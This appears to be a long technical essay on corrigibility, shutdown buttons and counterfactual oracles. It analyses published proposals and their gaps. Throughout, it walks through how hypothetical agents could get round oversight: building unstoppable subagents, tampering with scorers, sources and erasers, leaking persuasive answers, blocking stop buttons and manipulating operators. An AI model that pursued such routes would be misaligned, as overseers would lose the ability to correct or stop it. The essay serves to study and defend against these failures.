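| Terminate at once | 0 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
| Build a subagent, then terminate | 0.0009 | 0.0005 | 0.0014 |

The third plan has the highest total because the agent collects from both branches. The author patched this by setting u to zero in every history where the agent terminates itself. This reduces the plan's total to 0.0005, so the agent no longer gains by leaving its work to a subagent.

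Armstrong thought the patch might help, but an agent that carries on can still build subagents that maximise u. If a subagent adds 1 unit of u and uses up 0.5, the first plan's value rises from 0.00100 to 0.00105. The subagent keeps running when somebody uses the off-switch to stop the agent.

He had already described the design, "like most indifference designs", as "reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable". An agent is reflectively consistent if it approves of its own design and has no reason to replace it. It is reflectively stable if it will also build only agents that share the relevant property. The agent with the button is reflectively consistent because it gains nothing by removing its own button, but it isn't reflectively stable, because it will build a program without one. The post that proposed the off-switch now lists this flaw, and its author has since disowned the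 proposal, but the objection applies equally to the other indifference designs.

### Other oracles that the erasure doesn't cover

The agent that an oracle's constraint doesn't cover may be someone else's oracle, as in the earlier example of stock-market forecasters with separate random draws. If each of two draws erases one forecaster's answer with probability 0.01, both answers are erased with probability 0.0001, compared with 0.01 if the forecasters share a draw.

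A toy market from Armstrong and O'Rourke shows how much this matters. A company that would earn 6 if nobody saw a forecast earns 70% of that plus 60% of whatever forecast people read. Suppose two oracles with separate draws give the same forecast o, and reading it from one oracle has the full effect. Each then forecasts what the company will earn when its own answer is erased:

o = 0.01 × 6 + 0.99 × (0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × o)

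With two separate draws, the solution is about 10.4. Without any erasures, the self-fulfilling forecast would be 10.5, so the separate draws remove almost none of the circularity. Both oracles forecast 6 if they share a draw.

Neither oracle in this example has tried to influence anybody, but they might if they were copies of each other. An oracle that could rely on its copy to write the same text might choose a text that makes F easy to predict, because people would still read the copy's answer when its own was erased. An oracle that considers only what its own answer causes has no reason to do this, but one that treats its copy's choice as tied to its own might. Soares's question about an agent that plays against its own copy therefore matters in practice here.

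Operators can create the same problem after an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, which Armstrong and O'Rourke say they must not do. Let E₁ and E₂ be the erasures of the first and second oracles' answers. The operators want to know E(F | E₁, E₂), the expected value of F if nobody reads either answer. But if the first oracle can foresee that they will turn to a second one, its best answer is E(F | E₁), the expected value of F in a world where the first answer is erased but people usually read the second.

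This affects every answer the first oracle gives, including the ones people read, because the oracle must answer before it knows whether an erasure will occur. For the same reason, the ban should cover other questions that bear on F. If an erasure destroys a forecast of a company's share price and operators then ask for a forecast of its profits, investors may act on the second answer and move the price.

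Operators who have several questions can put them all under one draw. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the reward for m questions as

R = I_E (S(F₁, o₁) + S(F₂, o₂) + … + S(F_m, o_m))

so the operators see either all the answers or none. They may also start another oracle on further questions as soon as the first has shut down, provided no erasure has occurred.

Using several oracles can be dangerous even without erasures. Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, chooses its answer from a short list that its designers consider safe. If each answer is 5 bits long, the list has 32 entries. Two such oracles can produce 1,024 combined messages, and answers that are harmless separately may be dangerous together. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore consider several such oracles safe only if the operators can fully score each one's answer before they run the next.

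### Limiting influence instead of forbidding subagents

If nobody can define a subagent, designers might instead limit the AI's total influence on the world, whether it acts directly or through others. Armstrong's 2015 post calls such reduced-impact rules a partial answer, since they allow subagents but try to keep them from mattering. He thought the most promising version was to motivate an AI to leave no trace that anyone could detect in the future, since subagents would presumably count as traces. He worried that the definition of influence might also have gaps, which the permitted subagents could exploit.

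His 2020 post describes one such gap. An agent on a grid gets a reward when any robot reaches a blue button, and a penalty if its action changes how easily it could reach a red one. The penalty compares the world after the action with the world after doing nothing, assuming in both cases that the agent then follows a fixed policy π₀ for several moves, called a rollout. Suppose the red button is 8 moves away, π₀ walks towards it, and each move of delay multiplies the value of reaching it by 0.9. After a rollout of 3 moves, the button is 5 moves away and worth 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. The agent now builds a subagent that preserves the agent's ability to reach the red button while the agent follows π₀, but acts freely as soon as the agent does anything else. The agent follows π₀ in both hypothetical worlds, so both values are 0.59 and there is no penalty for building the subagent. The agent then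 actually stands still forever, which incurs no penalty because the formula compares standing still with itself. Since π₀ would have walked, standing still frees the subagent to act as it likes. The trick fails if π₀ also stands still, because the subagent then cannot tell the hypothetical world from the actual one.

### Why faithful copies may be easier to make

The philosopher Elliott Thornley gave a more practical reply in 2025. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) summarises his proposal as agents that compare only histories of the same length, so that they give nothing up to delay their own shutdown. Thornley accepts that it is hard to ensure such agents always prefer to create subagents that people can shut down. But he argues that copying an artificial agent is as easy as copying a long list of parameters, and an exact copy will have the same attitude to shutdown. To make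 an equally capable agent that resists shutdown, the first agent would have to change the right parameters without damaging the rest. That would probably mean training the new agent, and the first agent would then face the problem of getting another system to do what it wants.

Thornley adds that it is easier to watch for agents producing altered agents, and to train against it, than to guard against every possible kind of shutdown resistance. His agents wouldn't give up anything to make an early shutdown less likely, so they wouldn't give up anything to hide their subagents, and people would probably notice any attempt.

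A reader of Armstrong's 2015 post observed that humans are powerful minds but find it very hard to make subagents, since the whole problem of AI safety is trying to make one. The reply was that humans would be considerably better at making subagents if they could copy and modify their own brains at will.

Thornley's argument is strongest for agents that spread by copying themselves. It applies less to the program in the button example, which can be far simpler than its builder, or to a person the agent hires. It also weakens as agents get better at training other systems. Exact copies inherit any flaws in the original. Hudson objects that Thornley's agents treat even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as certain, much as the agent with the button plans for X = 0, and copies of them would do the same.

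### Proofs about corrigible successors

Several authors have tried to prove that an agent's successors will accept correction. Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) claims that its design avoids unstoppable subagents working on the main task. It also claims that the design gives the agent an incentive to protect the part of its reward function that encodes shutdown, so that successors keep that part. For subagents that work on smaller tasks, it claims only that all *likely* advanced agents would have an incentive to keep them stoppable. The result also depends on several formal conditions, physical design measures, and a world in which the agent can avoid triggering a penalty term.

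*A shutdown problem proposal* aims to make the agent's child agents, and their children in turn, respond to the button without manipulating it. The author was asked whether a subagent might lead to attempts to influence the button, and had no good argument either way.

Hudson transforms almost any goal into one that leads the agent to accept updates. The agent can refuse an update without penalty. Its reward for an action is the expected value under the original goal if the agent refused updates, plus a small bonus δ for accepting them. The agent therefore chooses the same actions as before but accepts updates to collect the bonus. The basic version has the same gap as the button, because the agent judges its actions by a branch in which it refuses updates. If a subagent adds 1 unit of value in that branch and building it uses up 0.5, the agent builds it.

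To close the gap, Hudson calls a goal *recursively corrigible* if an agent with that goal accepts updates and has reason to create only agents whose goals are also recursively corrigible. The paper adapts the transformation so that new agents inherit it, but assumes that the set of actions that create agents without this property is already known. Designers might be able to list those actions for a system that can create agents only through a single command. For a system that can write code, send messages and spend money, they would need the definition that Armstrong could not find.

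*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* gives the agent a *spawn* action for creating subagents and requires every spawned agent to inherit the agent's values exactly. The paper's multi-round theorem then bounds how often the agent will lie, act without approval or do something irreversible. Inheritance is built into the spawn action, so the theorem doesn't show that an agent would choose to pass its values on.

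The theorem's other conditions are also very strict. The agent adds up five scores with decreasing weights, and three safety margins must each exceed

2Mγ / (1 − γ)

where M bounds what it can score in one round and γ is the factor by which it discounts each later round. One of the margins can be at most the fourth weight, and M is more than four times that weight. The condition can therefore hold only if γ is below 1/9. An agent that values the next round at less than a ninth of the present one has little reason to build successors at all.

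The paper also considers successors that somebody has altered. It proves that no program can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate the corrigibility requirements. The proof uses an agent that misbehaves if and only if some other program eventually finishes running. A perfect checker could then tell whether any program ever finishes, which Alan Turing showed to be impossible. The result doesn't prevent designers from verifying a particular successor that they built to be easy to check. The paper also proves that a randomised check can efficiently test any agent over a limited number of steps, but a successor that misbehaves only after those steps would pass it.

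## Checking the devices that erase, switch and score

Even if an oracle builds nothing and recruits nobody, its safety still depends on the devices that carry out the query. Armstrong and O'Rourke say that the oracle cannot gain from a manipulative answer as long as the automated validation system is "not vulnerable to manipulation". They don't explain how to build such a system, and the process they describe needs at least five devices, not counting the one that makes the random draw.

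The argument for honest forecasting was about the true value F and the answer the oracle actually gave. The machine has only f, the value that the chosen source reports, and o, the answer that an internal system stored. Integrity requires f to match F, o to match the oracle's actual answer, and the eraser, switch and scorer to work correctly.

| Device | Its job | What the oracle can gain if it fails |
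|---|---|---|
| Eraser | Keep the answer from everyone after an erasure | A reader may change F, or release the oracle, in the branch that earns a reward |
| Shutdown switch | End the episode with a reward of zero before anyone reads the answer | Persuading a reader may earn a reward |
| Source | Report the true value of F | A false value may match a poor answer |
| Record of the answer | Keep the answer as the oracle gave it | A better answer may replace a poor one once F is known |
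| Scorer | Compare the two numbers and pass on the result | Any answer may earn the highest score |

### The eraser and the switches

Suppose a company's profit, F, is equally likely to be 6 or 14, and forecasts are scored by negative squared error. The best honest answer is 10, which misses by 4 either way and scores −16. Suppose also that a forecast of 0 would ruin the company if it leaked, making F equal 0 and giving the forecast a score of 0. If the forecast stayed hidden, it would score −36 or −196, an average of −116. The oracle therefore gains by answering 0 only if more than about 86% of erased answers leak. Making erasures rarer doesn't change this threshold, because the chance of erasure multiplies the expected scores of both answers equally.

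Free text is more dangerous, because one answer could contain both the honest forecast and a persuasive message. If the scorer reads only the forecast, adding the message does not lower the oracle's reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that release brings the highest possible reward, so even a tiny chance of a leak would give the oracle a reason to add it. Designers can prevent this with an answer field that holds a single number.

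The shutdown switch has to be far more reliable. In the earlier example, an honest forecast scored 0.9 and a persuasive text 0.1, so at P(E) = 0.01 the honest forecast's expected score was higher by 0.008. Suppose that whenever the switch fails, the reader gives the persuasive text the top reward of 1 and an honest answer 0. The persuasive text then becomes the better choice once the switch fails in more than about 1 in 124 of the episodes without erasure. If P(E) is one in a million, that threshold falls to about 1 in 1.25 million. Designers who make erasures rarer therefore need a more reliable switch.

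The shutdown button relies on a different switch, which replaces u with v after a press if X = 1. An agent that plans as if X = 0 expects this switch never to operate, so it has no reason to sabotage or maintain the switch. If reusing the switch's wiring would gain the agent 0.01 units of u, the agent would reuse it, and the next press would do nothing even with X = 1. Operators should therefore maintain and test the switch themselves.

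### What altering a record is worth

Suppose the oracle answers 10 and the true value turns out to be 14. It loses 16 points. If it could make the source record 10 instead, it would lose nothing, so the false record is worth 16 points in an erased episode. Before the draw, when the chance of erasure is 0.01, the ability to alter the record is worth

0.01 × 16 = 0.16

An oracle that knew F would be 14 would have answered 14, but the calculation also holds when the company's profit is equally likely to be 6 or 14 and the honest answer loses 16 points either way. In general, the ability to alter the record is worth P(E) times the residual variance, so it is worth nothing on a question the oracle can answer exactly and most on the uncertain questions people particularly want an oracle for.

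At P(E) = 0.000001, the gain falls from 0.16 to 0.000016. Making erasure rarer shrinks the incentive without removing it, and shrinks the reward for good forecasting by the same factor. A fixed penalty of 0.2 for each attempt would deter the oracle at P(E) = 0.01 if it applied whether or not erasure occurred. But if people decided when to impose the penalty, the oracle would have a reason to mislead them, which the zero reward was meant to prevent.

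The operators could lose much more than these figures show. If the oracle can make any answer score zero, or replace the stored answer after F becomes known, an honest forecast has no advantage over nonsense. This affects the 99 answers in 100 that people read.

The choice of scoring rule also matters here. The two squared-error rules compared earlier no longer favour the same answer once the oracle can alter the recorded value. With g(o) = o², the score is

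S_g(f, o) = 2fo − o²

An honest answer of 10 has an expected score of 100. If the oracle answers 1,000 and can make the source record 1,000, it scores a million. At P(E) = 0.01, the false record is worth almost 10,000. The negative squared error is safer in this respect because it can never exceed zero. Designers can also build the reward channel so that it cannot carry a number above the intended maximum, which limits what the oracle could gain by altering the scorer itself.

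A source can distort the answers even if nobody interferes with it. Suppose it has a 10% chance of reporting 0 because of a fault, and the oracle knows this. The oracle's best answer about the company is then 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, because it is rewarded for forecasting the report. Readers will take 9 as a forecast of the profit.

### The 2019 debate about the scorer

In the 2019 forum discussion of problems with counterfactual oracles, one participant asked how to secure the scorer and the container against a superintelligence, arguing that the design had only moved the difficulty there. The participant doubted that such an oracle's best strategy would be to forecast share prices correctly, since it might instead change the machine to agree with its answer. People couldn't catch this by reading the answers, because the rule forbids them to read the answers in the only branch where subversion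 is rewarded.

One participant replied that designers should fix the target data before anyone sees the answer, and then use a very simple rule to compare the two. The cryptographer Wei Dai developed this idea in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*. He treats an erased episode as supervised learning, in which a system learns from questions paired with correct answers, called labels. Here the label is the reported value f. People may see the question while they prepare the label, but the oracle's answer stays in protected storage until the label is final. A program then measures the distance between the answer and the label. Dai concluded that under these conditions the oracle could neither hack its reward nor make a self-fulfilling forecast.

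Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, objected that the loss comes from a physical system and that the oracle's predictions can affect it. He argued that making the grading system very hard to hack would have the same problem as keeping an AI in a box, because the designers would still be running something that looks for ways to hurt them. Dai asked whether the risk wasn't at least much smaller than if people prepared the labels after seeing the answers.

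It does seem smaller. If the label is complete before the answer leaves storage, the oracle cannot influence the label through the wording of its answer. A simple scorer is also easier to check. If answers and labels are whole numbers from 0 to 100, an auditor can run the scorer on all 10,201 possible pairs, but could not test a panel of experts on every possible essay.

The designers still have to get the label from some source, which may take months. Dai's procedure prevents the answer's content from affecting the label, but it doesn't prevent the oracle from interfering in other ways. Using several separate sources would help. If the designers use the middle value of three reports, and the oracle has an independent 10% chance of being able to alter each one, it has only a 2.8% chance of being able to alter at least two. There is no improvement if all three sources copy their figures from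 the same website.

Designers can also address the critic's point that nobody looks. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's account, an episode without erasure ends at once, but an erased one lasts until the score is ready, which takes three months if the oracle is predicting a share price three months ahead. The oracle has no work to do during that time, so designers can stop it as soon as it has answered and only then make the draw that decides on erasure. Any interference then has to start before the draw, so it may leave traces in the 99 episodes out of 100 where auditors are free to examine everything. This argument doesn't cover a copy that the oracle made before shutdown.

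Auditors can check some of the devices even during an erased episode. For instance, they can compare f with a newspaper without seeing the answer o. But they should keep the score secret until F is settled, because anyone who knows that f is 14 and the score is −16 can work out that o was 10 or 18.

### What training can and cannot settle

Christiano replied to Turner that gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a system's parameters to reduce its loss, won't optimise for hacking the grader. He considered the problem one of inner alignment, the question of whether a trained system acquires the aim its designers intended. An oracle that gave itself a loss of zero would escape further correction, but so would one that interfered with its training in any other way.

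Dai took this to mean that training might produce either of two systems. One tries to reduce the actual distance between its answer and the label, while the other tries to reduce the number that the scorer reports. They behave identically in every episode where neither tampers, so a thousand such episodes wouldn't show which one the designers had. The designers would need some other method to tell them apart, such as examining how they work inside.

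Dai then noticed that the first system isn't safe either, since it could reduce the actual distance by changing the label. The designers would want a system that reduces this distance while acting as if it cannot influence the label. He called this "a rather unnatural kind of agent" and added a note to his post saying that he had changed his mind. Such an assumption about the label would itself be a counterfactual constraint, but the designers have to instil it through training because they cannot write it into a formula.

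The discussion also covered whether a trained oracle would care only about the present question. A lasting alteration to the scorer is worth 0.16 on this question, but 160 over a thousand equally difficult ones. One commenter imagined a training method that completely randomises a system's parameters whenever it fails and leaves them alone whenever it succeeds. Given enough time, this process should end with a system that succeeds in every later episode, if one exists, and that system could be one that arranges its own future success.

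The commenter later agreed that this argument doesn't apply to gradient descent. Christiano said that most algorithms in use are known to converge, at least roughly, on the best reward within each episode. Evan Hubinger, another participant, still found it plausible that training would produce systems with longer-term aims, because such systems might be simpler or easier to find. The designers treat the shutdown switch as the end of the episode, but a trained oracle may have aims that extend beyond it.

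### Tampering with the reward function and with its inputs

Designers can also try to change what the agent maximises, so that it gains nothing by tampering. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) analyses several ways to do this, and treats tampering with the reward function separately from tampering with its inputs.

The running example is an agent on a grid that should push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. In one version, the program that calculates its reward wrongly rewards rocks. The agent can visit a user who will correct the program, or step on tiles that change the program directly. An ordinary reward maximiser tampers with the reward function by making the program reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both. In another version, the program is correct but relies on the agent's camera, and the agent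 can tamper with the inputs by adding fake diamonds to the picture.

In a counterfactual oracle, the scorer is the reward function, and its inputs are the reported value and the stored answer. A subagent that drives the company's profit to exactly 10 tampers with neither the scorer nor its inputs, because the source correctly reports 10 and the scorer works as designed. A remedy for tampering therefore wouldn't stop this subagent.

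Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent may have a reason not to tamper with its inputs if it needs the same information to plan. An oracle has little such reason, because it has already answered by the time the source reports and so loses nothing if the report is false.

### Remedies that fit an oracle

The first remedy, current-reward-function optimisation, protects the scorer. The agent judges possible futures by the reward function it has now, even if it expects a different one later. If an oracle answers 10 and the source will report 14, the oracle therefore scores that outcome as −16, even if it could make tomorrow's scorer return a zero. It gains nothing by altering the scorer, but it could still gain by changing the reported value to 10, because today's scorer would give matching numbers a perfect score of zero.

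Agents that act repeatedly can apply this remedy in two ways. An agent that considers how a new reward function would change its later actions has a reason to protect its present one. On the grid, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. An agent that ignores this effect neither avoids the user nor touches the tiles, and ends up collecting diamonds as intended. The distinction doesn't matter for an oracle that answers only once, because it has no later actions for a new scorer to change.

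Even then, the reward must depend only on the state of the world, not on which reward function is installed later. The reward function must also be private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions. An oracle's scorer wouldn't be private if investors could look up its settings and trade on them, since the oracle might then gain by changing the settings to move the share price. The remedy also needs an agent that can apply its present reward function to imagined futures, which a system that has only learned from past rewards may not do.

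Another remedy scores the agent with the reward function that would have existed if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy. This is a form of the policy counterfactual that Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed for the wristband robot. For an oracle, the safe policy could be to return a blank answer and do nothing else. The oracle would then gain nothing by altering the real scorer. Scoring the answer against the value the source would have reported after a blank answer would protect the source in the same way.

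This assumes that the agent can learn how the reward function comes about, and that the process works the same way in the real and imagined worlds. It also assumes that the reward function is private and that the agent cannot use it as a clue to how the world will develop. The agent may still have reason to learn more about the imagined reward function, and Everitt and colleagues warn that it might do so by forcefully interrogating its user. The agent may also ignore a real correction. For example, if an oracle's strange answer leads the operators to find and fix a fault in the scorer, the oracle will disregard the repair, because a blank answer would not have led to it.

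In direct learning, a related method, the agent treats what people tell it as evidence about the reward function they intended. This adds little for an oracle whose scoring rule fits on one line. It also requires the designers to specify how the evidence relates to people's intentions. The agent cannot learn this relationship from data because it never observes the intended rewards.

To prevent tampering with the inputs, Everitt and colleagues first consider a reward function that depends on everything the agent has observed and done. If some fixed course of action reliably completes the task, a function that rewards only that course will rule out tampering. On the grid, it would reward the agent only for taking one step up, moving right and then stopping. They admit that this may be impractical, since it would usually be easier to program the actions directly. To use this approach for an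 oracle, designers would need to know the right answer to every question in advance.

Their other remedy for tampered inputs, which comes from Bill Hibbard, bases the reward on what the agent believes about the world. An agent that has taped a fake diamond to its lens can still believe the goal area is empty, in which case it earns nothing for the picture. An oracle that had changed a report from 14 to 10 would still believe the profit was 14 and lose its 16 points.

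For this to work, the reward function has to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, and some of the agent's observations have to reveal the truth. The agent must also have no reason to alter its predictive model, which requires the model to be private and the agent to plan as if it would keep using that model. An oracle has to be scored using a belief it forms after the result is known. If the scorer used the oracle's belief at the moment it answered, an oracle that wrongly believed the profit would be 10 would get full marks for answering 10. At least the oracle's predictive model therefore has to keep running after the answer, which conflicts with the earlier precaution of stopping the whole oracle as soon as it had answered.

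Everitt and colleagues suggest combining belief-based rewards with current-reward-function optimisation, which would cover the scorer and both of its inputs. They prefer such designs to isolating or encrypting the reward process, because a sufficiently capable agent may get around most defences. But their analysis doesn't cover the eraser or the shutdown switch. Those two devices need physical protection, because an oracle with a perfectly protected score could still gain from a leak if the leaked answer made F easier to predict.

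## Deciding whether the random event should exist only in the agent's model

A random generator, an eraser and a switch must all work in a building that a capable agent may be able to reach. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) proposes an oracle that needs none of these devices. People read every answer the oracle gives, and the answer is erased only in the model that the oracle uses to choose it.

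### How Holtman's oracle computes an answer

Holtman uses two diagrams to describe an agent, one of a learning world and one of a planning world. The learning world is where the agent actually acts. At each step the agent records the previous state, its action and the state that followed, and a learning system turns this record into a function L that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. The planning world is a model that the agent's computer rebuilds at every step, using L to predict what would follow from the current state. The agent finds the policy with the highest expected reward in the planning world, then carries out that policy's first action in the learning world.

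A counterfactual planner uses a planning world that its designers have deliberately made wrong in some respect, whereas an ordinary planner makes its planning world as accurate as it can. Holtman's simplest example is an agent that runs indefinitely but plans only a fixed number of steps ahead, so it never starts a project whose benefits would come later than that.

The oracle's only possible action is to display a text on a screen. To choose the text, the computer copies the current state into the planning world, including the question somebody has asked. It then predicts what will happen if the screen stays blank, whichever answer it is considering. From the predicted future it reads off F, the quantity in the question, and it scores each possible answer against that value. The answer with the highest expected score goes on the real screen. In the notation used so far, the oracle picks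 the o that maximises

E_L[S(F, o) | blank screen]

where E_L is an expected value according to the learned model.

In the earlier toy market, the company earns 6 if nobody sees a forecast and 4.2 + 0.6o if people read the forecast o. With an accurate model, Holtman's oracle answers 6. An answer of 10.5 would come true in the real world, but the company still earns 6 in the planning world, so that answer scores −20.25 under the negative squared error. A twin network has the same structure, but here it is part of the program that chooses the answer, as well as a description of what the designers want.

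### What goes away with the generator

In Holtman's planning world, the screen is blank with probability 1 under every policy, so the expected reward is the expected score. The oracle has no random draw to force or prevent, and the sign of the score no longer matters.

The design also doesn't need secrecy. Holtman's oracle can know that people will read every answer, because it doesn't use this knowledge when it plans. Operators can therefore ask about a medical emergency without exempting the question from the rule.

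Editing a model also differs from learning that a rare event has happened. An agent that plans for a failed wire must also plan for the thunderstorms that usually accompany such failures. If the designers instead set the screen to blank in the planning world, they don't change the weather there or any suspicion the oracle has that it lives in a simulation.

Holtman builds a stop button in the same way. Pressing it stops the real agent but does nothing in the planning world, so the agent has no direct incentive to prevent a press. A lottery device that presses the button unless a ticket wins is useless to this agent, because the planning world contains losing tickets in their true proportion. But the agent still makes the bad bets, because it plans as if it would keep working after a press.

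### Rewarding only the direct effect of an answer

In the 2019 forum debate about counterfactual oracles, one participant suggested rewarding an oracle only for the natural direct effect of its answer, a term from causal inference. An action can change a result both directly and through an intermediate variable, called a mediator. The natural direct effect is the change in the result when the action changes but the mediator keeps the value it would have had under some default action.

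For an oracle, the action is the answer, the default is a blank answer, the mediator is F and the result is the score. If F₀ is the value of F after a blank answer, the natural direct effect of answering o is

E[S(F₀, o)] − E[S(F₀, blank)]

where S(F₀, blank) is whatever score the designers give to a blank answer. The example of the company shows how this differs from an ordinary reward.

| Answer | Profit if people read it | Score against that profit | Score against the profit of 6 |
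|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7.8 | −3.24 | 0 |
| 10.5 | 10.5 | 0 | −20.25 |

An oracle that gets an ordinary reward prefers 10.5, and one rewarded for the direct effect prefers 6. The subtracted term is the same for every answer, so it doesn't affect the choice. Given the same predictions, this oracle and Holtman's would always choose the same answer.

The participant thought the zero rewards and the shutdown in Armstrong and O'Rourke's design were unnecessary. The system would instead learn from a collection of random answers, with a random draw deciding each time whether people read them. This still uses a physical draw to gather data, but the draw no longer determines an answer's value.

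In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) extend the idea to agents that act many times. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate, like a user's political opinions. A path-specific objective counts only the effects of an action that reach the reward without passing through the delicate part. To calculate it, the designer replaces the delicate part's actual course with the one it would have taken after a default action.

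Their small example is an agent on its way to a melting ice cream. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the path, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes them in and earns 10. If the designers make the person's position the delicate part and hold it at "on the path", the agent calculates as if pushing would not clear the path, so it takes the long way for 1 point. But if the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short way. It would presumably do the same if another agent had pushed them.

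Real-world experiments can't in general measure such an effect beyond a single step. Suppose the agent's first action changes the traffic, which affects both the agent's later reward and people's opinions. The reward must be calculated from the traffic as the agent changed it, and the opinions from the traffic as it would otherwise have been. No single run of the world contains both. The owner of a simulator can get both by running it twice with the same random numbers and combining the results. An oracle that answers once is an easier case because its scoring rule is a known formula. Each time operators blank the screen at random and observe F, they can score every possible answer against F.

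Farquhar and colleagues also warn that removing an incentive makes an agent safe only if the delicate part is *stable*, meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. The honest forecast still changes the company's profit from 6 to 7.8 when people read it. A forecast with no manipulative purpose could start a run on a bank, whether the erasure is physical or modelled.

### Predicting a blank screen that nobody has seen

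Holtman points out that his oracle's learning system must predict what people do when the screen is blank, which is hard because the screen is never blank in the real record.

In the toy company, this can fail even if the oracle begins with the right forecast, 6. People read the forecast and the company earns 7.8. If the learning system ignores the forecasts and just predicts that the latest profit will recur, its prediction for a blank screen also becomes 7.8. The oracle displays 7.8, the company earns 8.88, and the forecasts climb towards 10.5. Once they reach it, the model fits each new observation perfectly. The oracle is then giving the self-fulfilling forecast that the design was meant to prevent, even though it hasn't tampered with anything.

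Holtman foresees such models, which match the record but whose predictions don't depend on the action that the designers feed in. One version predicts what will appear on the screen by simulating the agent's own hardware, so setting the screen to blank doesn't change its prediction. He expects that random exploration and a preference for simple models will usually prevent this. In the example, the preference for simplicity favours the wrong model, because "the company earns 10.5" is simpler than the truth. Random forecasts would show that this model is wrong, since a forecast of 8 leads to a profit of 9 and a forecast of 12 to a profit of 11.4. But these results show only that the company earns 4.2 + 0.6o when the forecast is o. The learning system also needs some actual blank screens to learn that the company earns 6 when there is no forecast.

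Holtman suggests using the occasions when people asked about something else, since the answer they received told them nothing about F and was therefore nearly as good as a blank screen. But those occasions may differ in other ways. If people ask about the company only after hearing bad news, it might earn 3 without a forecast at such times and 6 otherwise. Unless the record also includes the news, the oracle will answer 6 when it should answer 3. Accidental blank screens can mislead it too. If they occurred only during power cuts, the model will associate them with closed markets, and the data will have reintroduced the thunderstorm problem. A random draw avoids both problems because it blanks the screen regardless of why people asked.

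This brings the generator back, but much less depends on it. The generator only supplies examples to the learning system and doesn't affect the value of the present answer in the planning world. An oracle whose objective covers only the present answer therefore gains nothing by predicting or forcing the draw. A biased generator could still spoil the data, so operators should guard it, though mainly against faults.

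The oracle's integrity now depends on the software. If a programming error passes the real answer to the model in place of the blank one, the oracle becomes an ordinary forecaster that gains by making its forecasts come true. Operators who compare forecasts with results won't notice the error, and would prefer the faulty version, which correctly forecasts 10.5, to the sound one, which forecasts 6 for a company that then earns 7.8. To find the error, they would have to inspect the program, or blank some real screens and check the forecasts against those cases.

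The designers also need a system that plans as the diagrams describe. Holtman's agents use a modified form of model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a model of the world and then plans with it. A system that learns its actions directly from rewards has no separate model in which to blank the screen. Designers could reward it for imitating a counterfactual planner, but Holtman warns that this might take a completely impractical amount of training.

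Armstrong and Holtman disagree about whether an intelligent agent would keep planning in a false world. Armstrong distrusted quirks in an agent's reasoning, but Holtman's design depends on one. To the argument that a clever agent will remove its safety devices because they stand in the way of its reward, Holtman replies that this treats two agents as one. Only the agent in the planning world has that reward function, and the devices don't stand in its way there. The real agent just carries out the policy. This reply is convincing for a program that runs as written, but it gives little reassurance about a successor, which the planner would design to do well in the planning world.

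### Subagents and the agent's own hardware

Holtman acknowledges that his method suppresses direct incentives but leaves indirect ones. His example is a paperclip-making agent with a stop button, which may consider threatening to kill everybody who doesn't help. The button is useless in the planning world, but if people there react as real people do, the threat will work better once the agent has blocked their way to the button. The agent then blocks the real button as well. Holtman advises making sure the overseers would win any race to the button, since an agent that expects to lose has no reason to start one.

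An agent can also treat equipment that does nothing in its planning world as spare material. Holtman describes an agent with a terminal through which people correct its reward function. He reroutes the arrows in the planning world so that the agent gains nothing by influencing the terminal's future signal. The agent might still melt the terminal down to make paperclips, so he proposes keeping the terminal far from the factory and giving the agent a supply of metal that is easier to obtain.

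The oracle avoids most of this because its texts have no effects in the planning world. A text that recruits a helper or persuades somebody to open the computer can't score better there than the plain forecast. As before, this depends on coverage, so displaying a text must be all that the oracle can do.

For more capable agents, subagents are as much of a problem as they were with a physical event. The program in the earlier example added 1 unit of u and used up 0.5. In Holtman's planning world a button press has no effect, so the program yields a net gain of 0.5 units and the agent writes it. Holtman expects any subagent to lack the main agent's safety devices, because those devices would be useless in the planning world. He calls the general problem of stopping subagents unsolved.

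He treats the agent's expected utility in the planning world as a measure of its power, and his partial remedy is a device that stops the agent when that utility exceeds a limit. Suppose the limit is 1,000. If the agent expects 600 alone but foresees 1,200 with a subagent's help, the device will stop it before it finishes building the subagent. If it foresees only 900, it builds the subagent. If the expected utility later rises to 1,200, the device will stop the main agent but leave the subagent running.

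A different modelled event does better. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, compare utility indifference with Jessica Taylor's *causal indifference*, in which the agent maximises

E[u | do(no press)] + E[v | do(press)]

Here "do" means that the model sets the button directly and leaves everything that might have caused a press unchanged. The agent plans for both cases and ignores its own influence on which one occurs. Let v be 0 if everything has stopped after a press and −1,000 if anything is still running. The unstoppable program is then worth 0.5 − 1,000, so the agent refuses to write it. If a stop command reduces a program's value by 0.01, a program that obeys the button is worth 0.49, so the agent writes that instead. This setup plays the same role in the agent's model as the hidden mechanism that sometimes blocks the button and sometimes presses it, but there is no real mechanism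 for the agent to find.

The result depends on what counts as shutdown. Carey and Everitt define it to include shutting down any subagents, which is why v can penalise them. They acknowledge that the definition of shutdown has received little attention, and theirs brings back the question of what a subagent is. Besides obedience, they require people to be *vigilant*, which means requesting shutdown whenever letting the agent continue would be worse, given what they know. The agent must also be *cautious*, so that shutting it down does no harm on average and it can't protect itself by becoming indispensable.

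They prove that causal indifference meets all three conditions if some obedient policy exists, the penalty for failing to stop is large enough, and the agent's best policy already keeps people vigilant and is cautious. The last assumption is strong. In their counterexample, the agent gains slightly from manipulating its operator, who may then not request a shutdown they would have wanted. An agent with either kind of indifference manipulates the operator, although it would obey a request if one came. On average, the operator is worse off than if the agent had shut down. Both designs remove the incentive to influence the request, but the agent can still influence it while pursuing something else.

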